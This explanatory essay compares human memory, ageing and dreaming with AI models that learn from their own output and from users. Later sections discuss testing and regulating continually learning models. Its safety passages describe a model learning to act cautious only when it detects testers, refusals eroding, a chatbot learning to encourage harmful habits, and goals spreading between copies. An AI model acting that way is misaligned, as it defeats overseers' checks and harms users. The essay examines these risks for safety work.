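The result also depends on how learners choose. If they always adopt the more probable belief instead of picking at random, a single contrary example is enough to overturn the 80 per cent prior. Each learner then believes the latest example, and in the long run half of them believe that the relationship rises. With a 95 per cent prior, no single example is enough, and every later learner believes that the relationship rises. A slightly stronger preference can therefore go from having no effect on the outcome to deciding it completely. Always giving the likelier tag had much the same effect on the photographs of nurses and doctors.

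Experiments with invented languages found a loss of variety in people too. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two studies in which each participant learned a small artificial language from the previous participant's output. The first participant's language contained unpredictable variation, such as two ways of saying the same thing with no rule for choosing between them. Each learner had only a weak tendency to remove this variation, and might have seemed to reproduce it faithfully, but it disappeared over the length of the chain. Variation that followed a rule could still survive, so these people lost less variety than a model that repeats one sentence.

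### Learning from a biased model

In all these chains, people learned from other people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, placed a model between them. They first showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the trials, and participants largely corrected it afterwards.

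The researchers then trained an image classifier on the 5,000 answers. When shown new groups of faces, half of which were sadder, the classifier answered "sad" 65 per cent of the time. To find out why the bias had grown, they trained the same kind of classifier on other sets of labels. The table shows how far the share of "sad" answers exceeded 50 per cent.

| Training labels | Excess of "sad" in the labels | Excess of "sad" in the classifier's answers |
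|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct, with a few switched to "sad" | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random | 3 points | 50 points |

The classifier exaggerated the same small skew more when the labels were noisier. When the labels are random, nothing in the faces helps to predict them, so always answering "sad" is the most accurate strategy, as always answering "nurse" was. People's answers agreed with the correct ones only 63 per cent of the time, so the classifier could become considerably more accurate by favouring the more common label. If a developer trains a model on users' judgements, careless labels can therefore amplify a bias even if the errors favour neither label.

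Next, 50 new people judged 300 groups of faces. They answered, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. When the classifier disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's answer for that group also changed, from "sad" in 51 per cent of the first 50 trials to "sad" in 61 per cent of the last 50.

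To compare this with learning from people, Glickman and Sharot replaced the classifier with human participants who had studied the original answers. These participants answered "sad" 55 per cent of the time, barely adding to the bias. In two further versions, the researchers misled people about who or what they were learning from.

| Source of the answers | What people were told | Average shift towards "sad" | Answers changed after a disagreement |
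|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Classifier | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points | 11% |

The last shift is too small to distinguish from chance. Both the answers and the label mattered, and the label had the larger effect on whether people gave way in a disagreement. But the classifier was about three times as biased as the human source. Relative to the size of the bias they saw, people shifted at least as much when human answers carried an AI label as when they saw the real classifier. Much of the difference between the sources may therefore come from how biased they were. The experiment didn't test a group of people who answered "sad" 65 per cent of the time, and such a group might be nearly as influential as the classifier.

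The experiment also ran the feedback loop only once. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second classifier on the judgements of people the first had influenced, so they predicted but didn't measure that the bias would keep growing with each round.

A second task showed that the same kind of learning can help. People estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and then saw an algorithm's estimate. When the algorithm overestimated by about 25 points, people's own estimates rose by about 2 points, and by 5 in a longer follow-up. When the algorithm was always right, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms influenced people equally by the researchers' measures, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. If users don't notice that they have picked up a model's bias, they can't report it, and their feedback will tend to agree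 with the model.

The third experiment tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the pictures showed white men. They then showed people the faces of six men and women from different ethnic groups and asked them to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager. People chose the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing any generated pictures, and 38 per cent of the time after briefly viewing a series of them. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no increase. This is good evidence that skewed pictures affect people's judgements, but magazine photographs with the same skew might have had the same effect.

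Glickman and Sharot repeated the dots and the image experiments in follow-up studies and found the same effects. They leave open how long the effects last.

A more recent study, *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a bias learned from people can last for days. The researchers showed participants ten dots before applying heat to their arms. The dots supposedly marked how painful earlier participants had found the same heat, but the researchers had generated them at random, so they predicted nothing. At every temperature, people reported more pain after seeing high ratings than after seeing low ones. High ratings also raised their judgements of somebody else's pain and of the effort a mental puzzle took. The effect weakened only modestly over three days.

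The participants got new data on every trial, but it didn't fully correct their expectations. High ratings led them to expect more pain, so they reported more pain, which raised their expectations for the next trial. They also learned less from experiences that contradicted the dots, which fits the confirmation bias in the choice experiments. The participants' own ratings don't fully distinguish what they felt from what they thought they should say, but either would mislead a model that learned from those ratings.

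This seems to conflict with the faces experiment, in which people who knowingly learned from other people didn't become more biased. The most likely reason is that the invented ratings were far more one-sided than the answers of a partner who says "sad" 55 per cent of the time, and appeared to come from ten people instead of one. People whom the dots influenced most in one task also tended to be more easily influenced in the others, so a model that learned to exploit susceptible users, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did, might be able to influence the same people on many subjects.

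## Ageing, dreaming and hallucination in people

The experiments on human memory and judgement lasted from under an hour to a few days, but Karpathy's claim about people covers a whole lifetime. He told Patel that children can shock adults because they "haven't overfit yet", whereas adults return to the same thoughts, say more and more of the same things and learn more slowly, "and then everything deteriorates".

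This combines several claims that needn't all be true. What a person says and considers may become less varied, they may learn less from each new experience, and their knowledge may overfit their own past. The cause may be that they learn too much from their own thoughts. A retired teacher who tells the same five stories has lost some variety, but might still learn Portuguese and judge strangers well.

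Karpathy offered no experiments for any of this. Earlier in the conversation he said that people keep "a huge amount of entropy" and are noisier than language models, so he presumably thinks people collapse much less than models do.

### Children and unusual explanations

*Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* (Gopnik, O'Grady et al., 2017) tested how readily people of different ages accept an unusual explanation. In one task, participants learned that "blickets" make a machine light up. Some saw demonstrations in which the machine needed two blickets at once, a rule adults don't expect. Everyone then saw new blocks whose effects were consistent with the machine needing either one blicket or two. One of these, block D, was a blicket only if the machine needed two.

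In the other task, participants explained why two dolls played or refused to play on toys that looked risky. Western adults tend to credit a person's character even when the situation is the better explanation. The researchers scored each participant from 0 to 2 by how often they mentioned the situation. The table's last column gives the scores of participants who saw no evidence either way.

| Age | Called D a blicket after seeing that pairs work | Situation score without evidence |
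|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 0.93 |
| 6 (6–7 in the block task) | 56% | 0.43 |
| 9–11 | 60% | 0.55 |
| 12–14 | 28% | 0.24 |
| Adults | 25% | 0.38 |

With the blocks, openness to the unusual rule fell in two steps, around the start of school and around adolescence. But with the dolls, when the evidence pointed to the situation, 12- to 14-year-olds accepted that explanation more often than either 6-year-olds or adults. Without evidence, they favoured it less than any other group. They started with a strong assumption about character and gave it up when the evidence went against it. A steady collapse would not easily explain this, because the adolescents had more experience than the 6-year-olds.

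One weakness of the block results is that the statistical model that best fitted the answers about D included effects of age and of the demonstrations, but no interaction between them. Younger children may therefore have been more willing to call any doubtful block a blicket, whatever they had seen. When participants were asked to make the machine light up, however, the effect of the demonstrations did depend on age. After seeing that pairs work, 84 per cent of 4-year-olds used several blocks, compared with 53 per cent of 6- and 7-year-olds.

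Ordinary learning could explain part of the decline. Suppose a child at first gives the pair rule a 40 per cent chance and an adult gives it 5 per cent. If the demonstrations are ten times as likely under the pair rule, the child should then give it 87 per cent by Bayes' rule, and the adult only 34. The adult's reasoning is sound, and the adult's assumption will be right more often than the child's, because outside the laboratory one switch usually works one lamp. "Overfitting" is a poor word for this, because an overfitted pattern doesn't hold elsewhere. But knowledge can't be the whole explanation, given how the adolescents did with the dolls.

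Results from other tasks are less consistent. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* describes a dispute in which some researchers find that younger children explore more broadly, while others find that they repeat themselves more when exploring physical objects. *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* also describes the evidence as conflicting, though it lists a range of tasks in which children were more willing than adults to try another solution.

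### Exploring less with age

*Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023) tested how 281 people aged 5 to 55 explore. In each round, participants saw a grid of 64 tiles that hid different rewards, with similar rewards close together. They had 25 choices, and for each one they could try a new tile or return to a known one.

Older participants tried fewer different tiles and earned more. The youngest children explored so much that their average reward fell towards the end of a round, and the extra exploration didn't lead them to better tiles. The researchers also fitted a model of how each person generalised from known tiles, how much they sought out uncertain ones and how random their choices were. All three changed quickly in childhood and then levelled off. If Karpathy is right that "collapse continues to get worse", they should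 have kept changing through adulthood, at least up to 55, where this sample ends.

A falling learning rate can also be good design. Someone who wants the average of everything they have seen should use a step size of $1/n$ for the $n$th observation. In a stable world, the estimate keeps improving, but if the world changes after 10,000 observations, it takes another 10,000 to move the estimate halfway to the new value. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues that a long, protected childhood lets people search widely before they have to act efficiently. Engineers also move from wide to narrow search in simulated annealing, a method that begins by trying many poor solutions and gradually comes to accept only improvements.

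Later in life, people explore less again. Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, had about 300 younger and older adults choose between two slot machines. After four guided plays, participants had either one free choice or six. With six, it is worth trying the less familiar machine because there is time to use what they learn. Older adults chose that machine less often than younger adults in both cases. Younger adults also chose much more randomly when they had six choices than when they had one, and this increase was smaller in older adults.

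Yet the two groups did equally well. Older adults picked the better machine 76 per cent of the time and younger adults 75 per cent. Response times suggest why the older group's choices were less random. In the model that Phelps and colleagues fitted, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then chooses. If the threshold is low, a random fluctuation can decide the choice. The older adults had noisier evidence but higher thresholds, so they gathered more evidence before choosing. This caution made their choices less random and may have made up for the noise.

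Narrower exploration can still have a downside. *Less spatial exploration is associated with poorer spatial memory in midlife adults* found that people who explored a maze less while learning their way around it also tended to have poorer spatial memory, though this doesn't show which caused the other.

These studies compare people of different ages instead of following the same people for decades. Unlike a model, a person has no saved earlier version to test, and today's 20-year-olds differ from 70-year-olds in schooling and familiarity with computer games as well as in age.

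### Knowing more or learning worse

Some of what looks like cognitive decline may be a side effect of knowing more. *The myth of cognitive decline* (2014), by Michael Ramscar and colleagues, argues that older adults have more memories to search, which changes their test scores even if their brains process information as well as ever. The researchers trained computer models of learning on growing amounts of material, and the models reproduced the pattern of scores seen across adulthood. Teaching such a model more was enough to make it slower to recognise words, as Live Science's *The Myth of Age-Related Cognitive Decline* explains.

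They applied the same idea to a standard memory test in which people learn pairs of words, some related, such as "up" and "down", and some unrelated, such as "obey" and "inch". Scores fall with age. But someone who has met "obey" many thousands of times, and never near "inch", has good reason to treat the two as unconnected. *The mismeasurement of mind*, by Ramscar, Sun and colleagues, showed that a standard model of associative learning predicts the decline. A later paper with almost the same title, *The Mismeasurement of Mind*, adds that two people of the same age should differ in a similar way if one has had much more exposure to the language.

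Accumulated experience is a serious alternative to decline as an explanation, but it probably doesn't explain everything. *The developmental trajectories of executive function from adolescence to old age* tested people aged 10 to 86 and found that planning, working memory and the ability to suppress a response start to decline in people's twenties. It isn't obvious why a larger vocabulary would make someone in their late twenties worse at planning. *Using Network Science to Understand the Aging Lexicon* (Wulff, De Deyne and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the contribution of experience remains unclear. *Structural differences in the semantic networks of younger and older adults* found only fairly weak links between how people's knowledge of words is organised and how well they do on tests.

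According to *Prediction in the Aging Brain*, older adults have trouble learning new associations and dropping recent ones that no longer apply, but they do as well as or better than younger adults on tests of general knowledge. In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses old knowledge as it learns new tasks, so the closest match to ageing is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn new tasks.

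That loss is far from complete in people. *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change* reports that adults keep revising what words mean to them as the language changes. It also notes that both cognitive decline and lifelong learning could shape older people's associations between words.

### A fast memory and a slow one

People learn new things every day without losing their old abilities, and Hoel (2020), in *The Overfitted Brain*, notes that researchers have documented little catastrophic forgetting in humans. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation known as complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores an event after a single exposure. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, holds general knowledge and changes slowly. The hippocampus later replays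 recent events to the neocortex, which learns from them a little at a time, in between other experiences.

McClelland and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it began to make mistakes about other animals. It learned more slowly when they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, but it kept what it knew. The theory also explains why damage to the hippocampus often destroys recent memories but leaves old ones intact.

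Much of this replay seems to happen in sleep. *Functional Cognitive Disorder and Post-Concussion Memory Symptoms* describes how brain rhythms in deep sleep coordinate the reactivation of recent memories and their spread to the neocortex. A developer who mixes old examples into each update does something similar, but uses exact copies, while the brain's replay is looser. Hoel points out that the firing patterns researchers count as replay mostly don't match any earlier sequence, and that they also occur during quiet wakefulness. During sleep, the brain can't check a replayed memory against the outside world. If recall can distort a memory, as it apparently did for people placing objects on a screen, replay could too. The brain's replay may therefore be closer to a mixture of real and synthetic data than to a saved dataset.

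### Dreams as a protection against overfitting

Hoel proposes that the strangeness of dreams is useful. One day tends to resemble the next, so a brain that learned only from waking life would overfit to its routine. Dreams supply distorted experiences from outside that routine. In Medical Xpress (2021), Hoel says that "life is boring sometimes" and that a brain, unlike an artificial network, has no engineer who can switch off its learning.

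Hoel compares three features of dreams with techniques for making networks generalise. Dreams lack detail, much as dropout removes random parts of a network's input or activity. They also break ordinary categories, as when a house is also a spaceship. Engineers likewise train robots in simulations with randomly altered surroundings, which helped a robot hand solve a Rubik's Cube. Finally, dreams take the form of stories, which Hoel attributes to noise at the higher levels of a brain that understands the world through events. Some networks can generate training examples in a comparable way.

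The hypothesis makes testable predictions. Losing dreams should damage generalisation more than memorisation. Drilling people on one narrow task should make them dream about it. Dreamlike films or virtual reality might delay some effects of sleep loss. In an artificial network, bursts of distorted, self-generated input should slow overfitting, and Hoel suggests that the network should perhaps take smaller learning steps during these bursts.

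There is some evidence that dreaming counters overfitting. Long sessions of the video game Tetris reliably produce dreams about falling blocks, even in people with amnesia who can't remember playing. People who overtrain on telling visual textures apart get worse at it, and sleep restores their performance while a similar period awake does not. In a test of word pairs, sleep did little for plain recall but made the pairs more resistant to interference from competing ones. However, the last two results are about sleep, and dreaming is only one part of sleep.

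Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026) addressed the question more directly in *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*. REM (rapid eye movement) sleep is the stage with the most vivid dreams. The researchers gave people a riddle: "Zoe throws a stone and it lands in the sky. How?" (She is playing hopscotch, and in France the last space is called the sky.) People who hadn't solved it spent 90 minutes either napping or doing a jigsaw, then tried again. Before and after, they rated how closely 20 words relevant to the riddle were related to each other.

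| Group | Solved the riddle on the second attempt |
|---|---|
| Stayed awake | 4 of 20 |
| Napped without REM sleep | 1 of 20 |
| Napped with REM sleep | 5 of 44 |

After REM sleep, people rated distant ideas as closer than before and some obvious but unhelpful links as weaker, compared with people who had stayed awake. This is consistent with REM sleep loosening habitual associations. But the effect was small, and the differences in solving the riddle could have been due to chance. The researchers also couldn't control who reached REM sleep. Among the nappers whose brain recordings they analysed, those who reached it slept for 75 minutes on average and the others for 40, so nap length may explain part of the difference between them.

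In *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance*, Haar Horowitz, Esfahany and colleagues (2023) directly changed what people dreamed about by playing spoken cues to them as they fell asleep. The participants performed more creatively afterwards. This is better evidence that what people dream about matters, though the study measured creativity on a set theme rather than overfitting.

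Rival theories explain other features of dreams. The theory that dreams are a by-product of storing memories explains why recent tasks turn up in them, but not why only 1 or 2 per cent of dream reports relate to a specific remembered event. *Evidence for an emotional adaptive function of dreams* describes theories that dreams rehearse social life and danger, which would explain why both are so common in dreams. Hoel replies that many dreams are emotionally neutral. Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison suggested in 1983 that dreams remove unwanted connections. *REM refines and rescues memory representations* presents a newer theory of REM sleep and treats both their idea and Hoel's as compatible with it.

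The closest rival theory comes from *Waking and dreaming consciousness* (2012), where Hobson and Friston argued that dreams simplify the brain's model of the world. They already mentioned overfitting, and said that dreams need varied content to avoid it. Hoel objects that if dreams made the model simpler and more consistent, they should become less surprising as people grow up. But children's dreams are reportedly rather static, and adults' are stranger. Strangeness is hard to measure, however. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* notes that REM dreams score as the most bizarre on a scale based on storylines, while a scale that counts hallucination and distress may rank dreams from other sleep stages higher.

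Dreams are the brain's own output, so Hoel's idea seems to conflict with the experiments in which models got worse by training on their own output. When Patel mentioned the idea, Karpathy called it interesting but warned that people who learn from their own thoughts for too long also go wrong. The difference may be that a chatbot mostly writes what it already finds likely, whereas dreams, if Hoel is right, are unlikely by design, and a day of real experience follows each night of them. Adding noise doesn't always help, though, since dropout made the loss of plasticity worse in Dohare and colleagues' networks.

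### Seeing and hearing what isn't there

When people stop receiving real sensory input, their perception can go wrong within days. In 2004 Lotfi Merabet and colleagues published a study in which 13 people with normal sight wore blindfolds for five days. Ten of them had visual hallucinations, mostly starting after the first day, and knew that what they saw wasn't real. Some saw flashes or spots of light, and others saw faces, landscapes and ornate objects.

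Such cases fit a view of perception that *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming* sets out, in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensations and uses the senses to check. Bayes' rule shows how an expectation can win:

$$\text{odds after listening} = \text{odds expected} \times \text{strength of the evidence}$$

Suppose a light has come with a faint tone nine times out of ten, so a listener expects a tone with odds of 9 to 1. Then the light comes on without the tone. If the listener had no evidence from the ear, only the expectation would remain, and the odds of a tone would stay at 9 to 1. In a noisy room, where the sound reaching the ear favours silence by only 3 to 1, the odds are still 3 to 1 that there was a tone. In a quiet room, where the evidence favours silence by 100 to 1, the probability of a tone falls to about 8 per cent.

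Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett tested this in 2017. They repeatedly showed people a checkerboard pattern with a faint tone, then sometimes showed the pattern alone. People often reported a tone that hadn't played. Those who heard voices in daily life were more prone to this, whether or not they had a psychiatric diagnosis. The researchers modelled the results and estimated that expectation had more influence on what these people perceived. Participants reported tones by pressing a button, which doesn't prove they heard them, but the voice-hearers' greater susceptibility makes simple guessing a less likely explanation.

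A model that trains only on its own text is like the listener with no evidence, because nothing in that text can correct a mistaken expectation. But self-training changes the model's expectations, and the altered weights remain when fresh data returns, whereas the blindfold changed what people saw while their eyes were covered.

A chatbot's false statement has little in common with a human hallucination except the name. When CodeBot invents `sort_by_relevance`, it is continuing a text plausibly, often with little information about the subject, rather than misperceiving a function on a screen. The nearest human counterpart is what psychologists call confabulation, such as a confident guess about last Wednesday's breakfast. Merabet's volunteers could tell that the faces weren't there, while a chatbot typically presents its inventions in the same tone as everything else. The remedies also differ,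 because taking off a blindfold restores the missing input, but connecting a chatbot to a search engine helps only if the chatbot looks the matter up and finds a page not written by another chatbot.

### What people have that a self-training model may lack

The cause Karpathy proposes is the least supported part of his claim. The studies of ageing did not measure how much people learn from their own thoughts, so the narrowing they found could come from knowledge, caution or changes in the brain. Self-training also probably does less harm in people than in models, because people keep getting new information from the world. Someone who wrongly remembers a step at the bottom of the stairs finds out the next time they go down. Even a person who daydreams a great deal takes in hours of fresh data every day, much of it without choosing to.

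Karpathy recommends talking to other people as a source of entropy, though this works less well among friends who all share an assumption. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a reply on the blog thezvi, adds that people curate their own training data. This can help, as when a bored person takes up the cello, or hurt, as when a frightened person reads the same forum every night. Most models can't choose their data, because a developer picks it or users happen to provide it.

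A weak memory may help as well. Karpathy says that a language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice, which no person could do, and he thinks that forgetting details forces people to learn general patterns. When Patel asked whether this also protects people from collapse, Karpathy wasn't sure and called it almost a separate matter. He is wary of comparing models with animals, because evolution gives animals abilities they never had to learn, such as a zebra's ability to run after its mother within minutes of birth.

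New generations also replace old ones, so even if every adult became set in their ways, children would start with weaker assumptions and direct access to the world. Gopnik and colleagues suggest that this is how difficult inventions spread, because an idea that took one generation great effort can be easy for the next to adopt. An online learner that keeps updating the same weights for years has no such turnover unless its developer retrains it from scratch. Even then, the new model doesn't start fresh if its training data is mostly the old model's writing.

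## Whether tests and rules can keep up with a changing model

A developer who updates the same weights for years needs to check whether the model is still safe and useful, but most safety tests take place once, before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that the results go out of date if the model learns from its users. It imagines a government institute that tests CodeBot for dangerous abilities. The institute's report would stay valid if CodeBot were frozen, but if CodeBot kept learning, the report would soon describe a version no longer in use.

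The Initiative describes three ways this could happen within six months. CodeBot could learn to exploit security flaws from researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It could become more willing to comply, because people who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, and updates that reward user satisfaction would teach it to give in. It could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and be more cautious only when answering them. The experiments on user approval make the second quite plausible. The third is more speculative but would do more harm to testing, because even a new test would then produce the wrong result.

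Testing more often helps only up to a point. At Cursor's fastest rate of one update every five hours, a model would be updated more than 30 times during a week-long test. If the test conversations get into the training data, the model may also learn to pass the test without becoming any safer. Chan points out that, like the tests, many methods for making models behave as intended assume a single base model that doesn't change.

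A developer can't tell from this argument how soon a test result will go out of date. The music recommender described earlier changed little over six rounds of updates, while some image models that adapted without labels became nearly useless within one long stream of images.

### Mapping where a model could go

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes over time instead of testing a single version. They describe a system at any moment by what it can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities), such as refusing certain requests. Testers would try to map the combinations of capabilities and propensities a system can reach, and then forecast how a particular copy will change.

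Testers would make the map in a sandbox, a controlled setting where many copies of the system learn from long periods of simulated use. Some copies of CodeBot would get a fixed series of requests, some would work with simulated programmers who react to the answers, and others would choose their own next task. Some simulated users would try to corrupt CodeBot. At regular intervals, the testers would pause the learning, run their usual tests and record the results.

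The developer would then use these records to train a second model, called a predictive monitor. The monitor would forecast CodeBot's later test results from its current state and upcoming interactions, and estimate the forecast's uncertainty. After release, it could warn the developer before CodeBot reached a dangerous state. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the map to be more useful against accidental drift and the forecasts more useful against deliberate attacks.

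Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments of their own. The nearest example they cite is work by Bigelow and colleagues, who predicted how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context. Forecasting months of weight updates is much harder, and Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that it may sometimes be impossible.

One obstacle is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose two copies of CodeBot differ by 0.001 on some scale, and the difference doubles with each update. After ten updates it is about 1. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten updates.

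The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, states it settles into and doesn't easily leave. Every sandbox run might end in a harmless state while a different history leads to a worse one. Druck and Smith saw a mild version of this when nine runs of the same question about Twitch settled on different sets of streamers.

Testers can demonstrate either problem with one or two runs, but they can't rule it out without knowing how the system behaves in every possible state. If 1 per cent of histories led to a bad outcome, 300 independent runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of missing it. In a product with a million copies learning separately, 10,000 copies would have that outcome. The calculation assumes that simulated users behave like real ones.

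Developers could design systems that are easier to forecast. With a contractive update rule, each update makes two copies with different histories more alike, so small differences die out. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down under a closely related condition. But Miller and colleagues showed that it can settle on the worst model available, so a predictable system isn't necessarily a good one. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest limiting how much experience a system accumulates, and adding circuit-breakers that pause or reverse its learning when the monitor can no longer forecast its behaviour. A crude version that needs no forecasts would pause learning after a fixed number of updates until somebody has retested the model.

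They answer several people who might think all this unnecessary or hopeless:

- Some would say that filters on a model's output are enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that developers tune such filters to the released version, so a filter may miss new kinds of harm or catch them too late.
- Testers already fine-tune and attack models before release to see what they might become. These methods ignore what a particular copy will experience afterwards.
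- Users already build new agents from released models, which makes complete testing impossible anyway. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this is a problem, and see their proposal as part of the answer.
- Perhaps no general-purpose learner can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They accept that this may be true, but say that only experiments can settle it.
- Researchers on older kinds of online learning simply test a system after every step. For a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user, there would be too many versions and too many tasks.

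The last reply is convincing for personal assistants but less so for a product like Cursor's, where all users share one model and the company already tests each version.

### Whether a model's goals could change

A model's goals might also change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests three ways this could happen.

The first route is that developers lose control over what the model learns from. They can choose the tasks for ordinary training and remove those that reward bad behaviour, but a deployed agent learns from whatever job it has. The post compares this with people who become less honest about their time when their pay depends on billable hours. It also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. This route is the best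 supported of the three. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits because its simulated users rewarded it, though this doesn't show that it acquired a lasting goal of its own.

The second is value systematization, a term from the researcher Richard Ngo for coming to treat many separate values as cases of one simpler value. Ngo's example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about total welfare. An agent trained to be helpful, honest and harmless will sometimes face conflicts between these aims, and may start to put one of them first. A model that keeps learning could save that priority and apply it everywhere.

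One objection is that an agent can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and that developers can train it not to question its instructions. But according to the post, planning already involves questioning smaller goals, although the step from there to questioning the highest goals is less obvious and other researchers disagree. Without experiments on agents that learn for long periods, this route remains a guess.

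In the third route, goals spread between copies through shared notes or weights. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that a copy which wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its goals on, while most other copies don't, so such goals could spread even if they were rare at first. Some chatbot personas have encouraged users to post prompts that recreate them elsewhere, which is some indirect evidence for this. Those personas needed users to spread them, but copies with a shared memory would not need human help.

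Testers would find such changes hard to reproduce before release. They can write a false memory as large as a real one, but inventing months of events that follow plausibly from one another is much harder.

Learning could also improve a model's behaviour. If an agent handles a new situation badly, its developer could correct the agent within days, which may work better than adding another written instruction. Readable memories would give monitors more to inspect, and an honest agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better. But according to the post, a method that teaches skills well may not teach values equally well.

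The paper says the risks are much greater when updates are unbounded, meaning that the model can come to differ from the tested version by any amount, and when people can't read what it has learned. It says companies are somewhat unlikely to release such a model to the public, though competition could push them to. They might instead use it internally and release tested copies, which would leave much of the risk inside the companies.

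### Gates, limits and ways back

A test gate runs a set of tests before each update and blocks the update if a score falls too far. It catches sudden drops in anything it measures. It misses problems that no test covers, as OpenAI's release tests missed flattery in GPT-4o, and it can also miss slow changes in the scores it does track. Suppose CodeBot refuses 95 per cent of malicious requests on release day, and each update lowers this by 0.1 percentage points. If the gate blocks only versions that score more than 2 points below the one before, it will pass every update, even though the refusal rate will have fallen to 90 per cent after 50 updates.

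| Updates since release | Malicious requests refused | Change since previous version | Change since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | −0.1 points | −0.1 points |
| 20 | 93.0% | −0.1 points | −2 points |
| 50 | 90.0% | −0.1 points | −5 points |
| 100 | 85.0% | −0.1 points | −10 points |

Every update would normally pass, and at one update every five hours the whole decline would take three weeks. Comparing each version with the release version would reveal the decline after about 20 updates. A stricter limit on each update would help less, because with 1,000 fresh test requests per version, even a 2-point limit would block about 2 per cent of harmless updates by chance, or about 35 a year. Detecting a drop of 0.1 points would take roughly 380,000 requests per version. Screening the training data wouldn't solve the problem either, because data that looks harmless can still make a model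 worse.

A drift limit requires a new test whenever a model moves more than a set distance from the version that testers examined. This catches slow change that adds up, but it depends on how the developer measures distance. Suppose CodeBot's chance of refusing one dangerous kind of request falls from 99 to 1 per cent, and one in 10,000 requests is of that kind. Suppose also that its chance of indenting with tabs falls from 90 to 50 per cent in one in ten requests. Measured by average KL divergence, the harmless change is about 80 times as large as the dangerous one. A developer would therefore need separate limits for rare but important requests. A tight limit also stops a model from learning things it should.

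Update logs record what data went into each update and how the model changed. They don't prevent faults by themselves, but they help people work out whether original training or later learning caused one. Each of Cursor's training cycles uses billions of tokens, far more than anyone could read, so even with a complete log, people may not be able to tell which examples mattered. Keeping these logs may also conflict with promises to delete users' data.

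Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, works best when a fault appears suddenly and someone notices it soon. If the fault appeared in one update and stayed, a developer with 1,700 saved versions can find that update by testing about 11 of them, because each test halves the range. With gradual drift, there may be no single bad update. Rollback also discards useful learning, and it can't retract answers that have already entered public code, stored notes or people's beliefs.

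Another approach is to separate the parts of a model that should stay the same from those that learn. An adapter learns while the original weights stay frozen, but the model's answers depend on both, so the adapter can override a refusal that the frozen weights would have produced. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests looking inside the model instead. If researchers knew which internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every update and perhaps find damage before the behaviour changed. But current methods mostly describe a fixed model, and reliable tools for following such features through training don't yet exist.

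A system can also store what it learns as readable text instead of changing its weights. Such notes are easy to delete, and a person or a filter can check what the system retained. A check would catch a note such as "never refuse this user", but it could miss a plausible falsehood such as `sort_by_relevance`, or several notes that are harmless separately but harmful together. Agents can also easily copy text files, so bad notes could spread more easily than altered weights. Some researchers doubt that notes can ever replace weight changes for the hardest work. The LessWrong post quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that a model couldn't invent whole new fields of knowledge while keeping all that knowledge in its context window.

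### What European law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, already covers feedback loops in "high-risk" systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take measures against any loops that remain. High-risk uses include recruitment, education and law enforcement. The rule would clearly cover a recruitment tool that retrains on data about the people it helped to select, but probably not an ordinary coding assistant like CodeBot.

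The rule doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, partly because the technical standards were late. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the regulation doesn't specify whether learning alone could count as such a change.

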